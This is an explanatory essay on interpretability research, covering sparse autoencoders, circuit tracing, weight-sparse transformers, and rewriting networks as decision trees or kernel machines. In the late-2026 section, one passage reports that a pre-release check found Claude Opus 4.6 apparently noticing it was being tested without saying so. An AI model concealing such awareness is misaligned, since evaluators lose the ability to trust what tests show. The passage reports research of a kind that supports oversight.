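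In practice, one concept can be split across several features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. They also looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, output the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with this word, but no feature was active on all twelve. Training with more features made each feature more specific, so extra computation does not solve this problem.

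Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. In March 2025, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and gave the method a lower priority. Autoencoders can still find features that nobody thought to look for because, unlike linear classifiers, they don't need labelled examples of what they detect.

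### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing draws these influences as a graph for a single answer. It replaces some of the model's layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the autoencoder.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The transcoder takes the activity entering the MLP layers as input and learns to predict their output using sparse features. Each feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features. On average, 235 were active per token.

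To explain an answer, they run the prompt with the original attention patterns held fixed and the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. They add whatever the transcoder failed to predict as *error nodes*, so that the result matches the original model exactly on this prompt. Then they calculate how much each active feature $s$ contributes to each later feature $t$:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

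where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection, which a backward pass provides. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers keep only those with the most influence on the answer. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit would be computationally hard. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones. The finished graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the original model.

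Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A direct route from Dallas to Austin operates at the same time. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of such graphs, notes that researchers found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

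In response to another prompt, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features at the line break altered how the second line ended, while the same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for rhyming words active in advance in about half of the poems they examined.

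For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The explanation is therefore incomplete even for simple addition.

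### How much the graphs account for

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the cases that worked, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested a transcoder without error nodes on a smaller, 18-layer model. On prompts where the model's prediction was correct but not very confident, replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged half the time. The transcoder's average error in rebuilding the MLP outputs was 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

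Pruning the graph loses more information. One score measures how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. In one example, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. A graph that fits on a page can therefore leave out much of even the computation the features capture.

The experiments on the original model are the best evidence for the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers. The researchers usually tried changes over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes a hypothesis easier to confirm.

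Some failures result from holding attention fixed. The model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had selected 1945. In another case, the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

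Someone using a forest can at least list every rule behind a prediction exactly. The graphs give only an approximate account, but they can show an intermediate idea, such as "Texas", that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

### Training a network to be readable

These methods try to untangle a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to train networks that were less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit can then connect to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

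They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the error below a set limit. They fixed the activity of each removed part at its average. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models that were equally good at predicting code.

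The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is active at any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. Unlike the graphs from circuit tracing, this circuit consists of the model's own units and weights. It could do the task nearly perfectly by itself, and removing such circuits from the model severely damaged performance.

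Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is much better evidence that researchers understand a circuit than giving it a plausible label.

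A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of the same ability. At a fixed total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse, though a wider model can improve both. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the best dense ones. The circuits they explained by hand were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, some units still mixed several concepts.

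*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in a sparse model can be explained individually, unlike those in a dense model. Since both models are transformers, the model family alone cannot explain the difference in opacity. The sparse model's need for more compute fits Elhage and colleagues' idea that mixing features lets a network do more with fewer units. But some of the extra compute is due to units that stop working during training and software that handles sparse matrices poorly, so a factor of 1,000 may overstate how much more compute a readable model needs.

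### Recovering the prompt is not an explanation

The hidden layers of a standard language model almost certainly preserve enough information to identify its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that with random starting weights and ordinary training, these models are *injective* with probability one, meaning that different prompts always produce different hidden states at the last token.

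A one-unit version of exclusive-or shows why exact collisions are so unlikely. A unit that computes $x_1+x_2$ gives the same output for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the weights are 1 and 1.01, the four points give 0, 1, 1.01 and 2.01, and anyone who knows the weights can recover the input from the output. Two random weights are almost never exactly equal. The proof for language models is much more complicated and requires smooth activation functions, but it also shows that collisions need an exact coincidence among the weights.

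To test this, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any of the models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the text from the hidden states. Because the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, the algorithm can work one token at a time. It uses gradients to choose candidates for the next token and tries them until one reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. It needs the hidden states at every position, not just the last.

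The guarantee applies only to real text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, so an input constructed to produce the same output as the original may look nothing like it.

The result matters for privacy, since a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text. But it does little to explain how a model reaches its answers. A user who wants to know why a model refused a request already has the request, so recovering it from the hidden states doesn't help. The theorem also holds for a network with random weights that has learned nothing.

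Other model families can pass the same test. In the exclusive-or SVM, a point's similarities to the four stored points determine its distance from each of them, and so its exact position. But being able to recover the position doesn't explain how the SVM classifies the point. Similarly, finding information in a hidden state doesn't show that the network uses it. The unit with weights 1 and 1.01 outputs 1 for $(1,0)$ and 1.01 for $(0,1)$, but a later layer might treat those two values as the same.

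### The state of the work in late 2026

Despite the faults of sparse autoencoders, Anthropic has kept using them to examine worrying behaviour in its models. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two practical problems: even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activities, and many features only track things like syntax. They tried averaging the model's internal activity over a whole turn of conversation before applying the autoencoder. An AI judge preferred the resulting features as a description of the turn 77 per cent of the time, but they were worse at picking out one turn from ten (74 against 95 per cent).

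Some newer tools translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During a check of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. The sentences are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

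Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report when asked. Claude has more difficulty reporting most of its other internal activity, so asking a model about its own workings would reveal only part of them.

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has fully explaining models as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write.

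Researchers at the startup Goodfire are far more optimistic about ordinary networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata presents the working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic units. He blames design faults in early image networks, made worse by weak tools for studying them. Almost no units in the last layer of GoogLeNet were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100 per cent were after later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He also believes that people can now understand most units in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

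In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that the units in MLP layers are predictable and have concise descriptions. They allow a unit to have several modes; for example, a unit may usually respond to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as readable. Elhage and colleagues would probably call such a unit polysemantic, while Tigges and colleagues describe each mode and use the surrounding circuit to determine which one applies.

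The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own units without first training a second model to separate them, and superposition is a much weaker reason to consider networks unusually opaque. Researchers would still have to work out how millions of labelled units combine to produce an answer.

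## Would another kind of model with the same ability be easier to understand?

People who object to the opacity of large neural networks often propose building AI from clearer parts, such as logical rules or diagrams of cause and effect. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that this would probably not help, because language models are hard to read mainly because of what they have learned. People write about things that exist, used to exist or could never exist, so a model that predicts text well must represent an enormous range of subjects. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that any other model that predicted text as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would also be very hard to interpret at first.

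1a3orn adds that the known alternatives with many connected units would be harder to understand. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and even reading the strength of one connection could take a lot of work on an analogue device that imitated them. By contrast, anyone who has a neural network's matrices can copy them, rerun them on the same input and change any number.

Nobody can yet test directly whether another kind of model with the same ability would be easier to understand, because only neural networks predict text this well so far. The closest comparison is with weight-sparse transformers, which provide some evidence that it would be, because their circuits are much smaller than those of ordinary transformers of equal ability.

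### Names on the nodes

Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), explains why the alternatives look clearer than they are. His example is a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

The model's calculations don't depend on the names of its nodes. The same diagram could show how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If someone replaced the names with random strings, a reader could no longer tell what the model was about. Finding out what an unnamed node stands for is the same kind of work as finding out that a unit in a neural network responds to trees. Even when a node is labeled "tree", someone has to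 check that it tracks trees.

The argument applies best to quantities that a model learns to compute. When a decision tree tests blood pressure, we know what the number means because a device measured it. A network trained on the same patients has the same named inputs, and only its hidden units lack names. If a causal diagram had hidden nodes learned from data, those nodes would lack names too.

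At the scale of a language model, nearly all the nodes would be of this kind. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. A typical entry in a causal diagram with that many arrows might be that node 31,870,452 affects node 6,204,118 with a strength of 0.03, which is no clearer than a number in a matrix.

Programmers could avoid unnamed nodes by entering every fact by hand. But even the fact that tyres are usually black has exceptions, such as muddy tyres, and a program with all such facts and exceptions would be too long for anyone to follow. A program that learned the facts instead might be short and clear, but the program that trains a language model is also short and clear.

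A reader commenting on Wentworth's post agreed with the main point but considered the title too strong. The reader argued that a model with 5 parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but that people can read neither if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another reader replied that a model can manage with far fewer parameters only if its designers already understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn.

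### Must a good predictor be complex?

A theorem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) seems to support 1a3orn's claim. It concerns infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity $K(\omega)$ of a sequence $\omega$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor $p$ is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol, and $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. A predictor *learns to predict* a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point.

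Legg proved that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $n$,

$$\text{if } p \text{ learns to predict every } \omega \text{ with } K(\omega)\le n,\quad\text{then}\quad K(p)>n-c.$$

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor. At each step, it runs the predictor on the sequence so far and adds the opposite of the guess. For example, suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on defeats it. In general, a program can generate the defeating sequence by running the predictor and reversing its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can predict every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the defeating sequence must have a complexity above $n$, so the predictor's complexity can't be much lower than $n$.

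The theorem is about predictors that can handle *all* sequences up to some complexity, but a simple predictor can still handle some very complex ones. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by 0s forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be wrong on about half of the random bits and right on every bit after them.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also practically impossible to compute. Legg showed that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can generate the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. This predictor tries all programs up to a certain length, so it is far too slow to use. The theorem also doesn't account for how many mistakes a predictor makes before it succeeds, but a useful language model has to predict well after limited training.

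Most importantly, the theorem does not limit how simple a *trained* model can be. Legg's predictor reads the whole sequence so far, so it can learn from it. For a language model, the equivalent is the training program together with the untrained network, and a programmer can write a basic version in a few hundred lines. The theorem does not apply to the billions of trained parameters that this program produces from the data.

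A simpler counting argument supports 1a3orn better. Suppose a model has to store the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of answers, so a model that can store any of them needs at least a million bits, whatever kind of model it is. A model that stores a lot of information therefore has to be large, but it could still be well organised. An encyclopaedia also contains many millions of bits, and anyone can look up an entry.

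### Building models so that people can check them

One argument for replacing today's networks comes from computer security. Engineers who need a complex product to be secure usually restrict how people may build it, because securing an arbitrary product afterwards is much harder. For example, a programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of repetitions can be sure that the program will eventually stop, but it may be impossible in practice to tell whether an arbitrary program downloaded from the internet will. Similarly, researchers could look for training methods that produce only models people can check, instead of training a model freely and trying to interpret it later.

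This is a good objection to the idea that a model's ability alone determines how opaque it is. But restricting how a model is built can make it less capable or more expensive. 1a3orn points out that experts spent hundreds of thousands of hours on specialised programs for tasks such as recognising images and translating text, and that neural networks a student could put together then outperformed those programs. A restricted model can also still be a neural network, as weight-sparse transformers are, though they are expensive.

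### Where a simple model is enough

For many everyday predictions, the opacity may be avoidable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily harder to interpret. She focuses mainly on structured data, which means tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or income. She finds that when such data is well prepared, logistic regression or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a deep network, a random forest or boosted trees (which add up many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). She therefore distinguishes simple models from complex ones, and counts forests as complex along with networks.

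Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if clerks enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate.

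Rudin also argues that a readable model can lead to better predictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Understanding the results let the team correct errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, which improved the predictions significantly.

Recent comparisons partly support her. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets by F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. On five of the data sets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best complex model. On the other two, it trailed by 0.10 and 0.19. The standard neural network did worse than boosted trees on six of the seven. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also reports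 that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on data in tables, so there is often little reason to use a network for such data.

The accuracy a readable model loses also depends on how short it has to be. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per input and some surfaces for pairs of inputs. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real data sets, the explainable model averaged 0.908 and the best boosted trees 0.909, but the explainable model needed an average of 2,278 components. Models with about 100 components were 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points behind the leading methods across all 40 data sets, which included 16 artificial ones.

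A person can look at each curve of an explainable boosting machine separately, but few people could keep 2,278 components in mind. In some applications, a loss of one percentage point would be worth accepting for a model that fits on a page or two. In others, such as screening millions of people for a disease, the same loss could affect thousands of people.

Other results are less favourable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a model whose curves can depend on a few conditions, which allows some interactions. The model matched or beat boosted trees on three data sets and did worse on eleven.

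It is also hard to know in advance which simple model will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, but did not compare them with complex models. Features of the data, such as how linear it was, helped to predict which method would do best when the task was to predict a number, but not when it was to predict a class. Explainable boosting machines did best overall on both kinds of task. Methods that search for the smallest good decision tree produced smaller trees than ordinary tree methods, but took about 100 times as long to train.

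A single pixel has no meaning of its own, and the effect of a word depends on many others, so curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs can't describe images or text well. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, and hopes that researchers can build some interpretability into the networks themselves.

### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

One way to test whether the kind of model matters is to rewrite a trained network as another kind that computes the same function. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to do this with a decision tree. A rectifier network is linear for any fixed set of active units, so a tree can test whether each unit is active, one after another, and store a linear formula in each leaf.

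The exclusive-or network with $f=h_1-2h_2$ has two hidden units. The first is on when $x_1+x_2$ is above 0, and the second is on when that sum is above 1.

| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $x_1+x_2\le 0$ | $0$ |
| on | off | $0<x_1+x_2\le 1$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
| on | on | $x_1+x_2>1$ | $2-x_1-x_2$ |
| off | on | never | – |

This tree has three leaves and describes the network completely. Each of its tests combines both inputs and each leaf contains a formula, whereas the usual tree for exclusive-or tests one input at a time and gives an answer in each leaf.

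Each additional unit can double the number of leaves, because it can be on or off in every existing case. A tree for $n$ units can therefore have up to $2^n$ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 units. Aytekin notes that a single layer of 64 units would make the tree intractable, with at least $2^{64}$ branches, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. If the units have smooth activation functions instead of piecewise linear ones, an exact tree needs infinitely many branches.

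Many patterns may be impossible, as one was in the table. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute $y=x^2$ for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5, and found that only 5 of the 16 leaves were possible. The resulting tree is easy to read, and it shows that the network computes $3.47x-2.83$ for every $x$ above 1. At $x=10$ it would output about 32 instead of 100.

How many patterns can occur depends on the number of inputs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the formula for one hidden layer of $m$ rectifiers with random weights and $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs:

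$$\sum_{i=0}^{n_{\text{in}}}\binom{m}{i}.$$

| Inputs | Patterns with 20 hidden units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

Deeper networks could have many more patterns than a single layer with the same number of units. But when Hanin and Rolnick trained deep networks on handwritten digits, they found far fewer than the maximum. On a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space, the number of patterns stayed close to half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for 60 units. This doesn't establish a small count for whole images, because the limit they proved is again $2^m$ when a network has at least as many inputs as units, and even a small picture has hundreds of pixels.

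A network with more linear pieces can be more accurate. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a way of setting the starting weights that creates far more pieces than ordinary training does. On simple test problems, this method reduced the error by orders of magnitude for a network of the same size. The tree for such a network would be much larger than that for a less accurate one.

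Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the tree manageable by building only the branches that training cases reach. The tree then has at most one leaf per training case, and users can add branches if new cases need them. Extrapolating from smaller tests, they estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes to convert. An earlier exact method would take about $6\times10^{49}$ years.

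A prediction from that tree could still involve 10,000 tests, each on a weighted sum of all the inputs. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand, and use them mainly to calculate how important each input is. For a single prediction, the weights in the leaf are the network's gradient, which one backward pass would also give. The tree also gives the exact limits within which that gradient holds. At $(0.2,0.6)$, for example, it shows that the slopes of the exclusive-or network stay at 1 as long as $x_1+x_2$ is between 0 and 1.

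Rudin argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, so the model would have been interpretable all along. The last step doesn't follow, because the converted trees are completely faithful to the network but usually no easier to understand.

Converting in the other direction, from a tree to a network, can save a lot of space. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network of $M$ units can represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves if the tree's tests may combine several inputs. The network is smaller because many branches share the same units. Writing out every branch separately hides this shared structure, as does rewriting a random forest as a single tree.

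### Rewriting a network as a kernel machine

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) rewrites networks in the form of a support vector machine, which is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its error.

Suppose the model's output for training example $x_i$ is too low. Training moves the parameters along $\nabla_w f(x_i)$, the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, to raise it. This also changes the output for a new input $x$, by an amount proportional to $\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_i)$. If this product is large, whatever the model learns from $x_i$ also affects its answer for $x$. Adding up the products over the whole of training gives the *path kernel*,

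$$K(x,x_i)=\int \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_i)\,dt,$$

and the trained model is

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where $b$ is the output before training and $a_i$ reflects how wrong the model was about example $i$ while it was learning.

The equation is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps. Domingos considers it a good approximation in practice, but leaves open how well it holds for larger steps. The result also differs from an ordinary kernel machine, because $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the new input $x$. In an SVM, each stored example has the same weight in every prediction.

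Domingos believes that the result makes deep networks much easier to interpret, because their weights combine the training examples in a known way. It does identify precisely which examples influenced a prediction, which helps explain how the parameters arose from the data. But using it requires a record of the parameters throughout training, and every training example can contribute, not just a small set of support vectors.

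The path kernel's measure of similarity is also harder to understand than an ordinary kernel's. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that people usually choose a kernel by hand, and can interpret a prediction by looking at the training examples closest to the input. With the path kernel, two inputs are similar if the same parameter changes affect both, even if they look nothing alike. A researcher would have to understand the network to learn why it treats two photographs as similar. The theorem also covers linear regression trained by gradient descent, so having this form doesn't make a model opaque or readable.

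### Keeping the function or only the ability

Converting a model to another kind without changing its function keeps everything that makes the function complicated. The conversion can still make some questions easier to answer, such as where a linear formula stops being valid or which training examples mattered. Rewriting an SVM as a network, for instance, helped by providing layers through which to trace a prediction. The whole model becomes much easier to read only if its function has a short description in the new kind of model. For example, the rule "positive if an odd number of entries are 1" is far shorter as a network than as a tree.

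Replacing the function with a simpler one can aid understanding far more than translating it into another form. The three-rule model that Rudin compares with COMPAS ignores most of the information that COMPAS uses, so the two are bound to disagree about some people, but overall they are equally accurate. A court that only needs accurate predictions can use the three rules, but they don't explain why COMPAS gave someone a high score, because they describe a different model.
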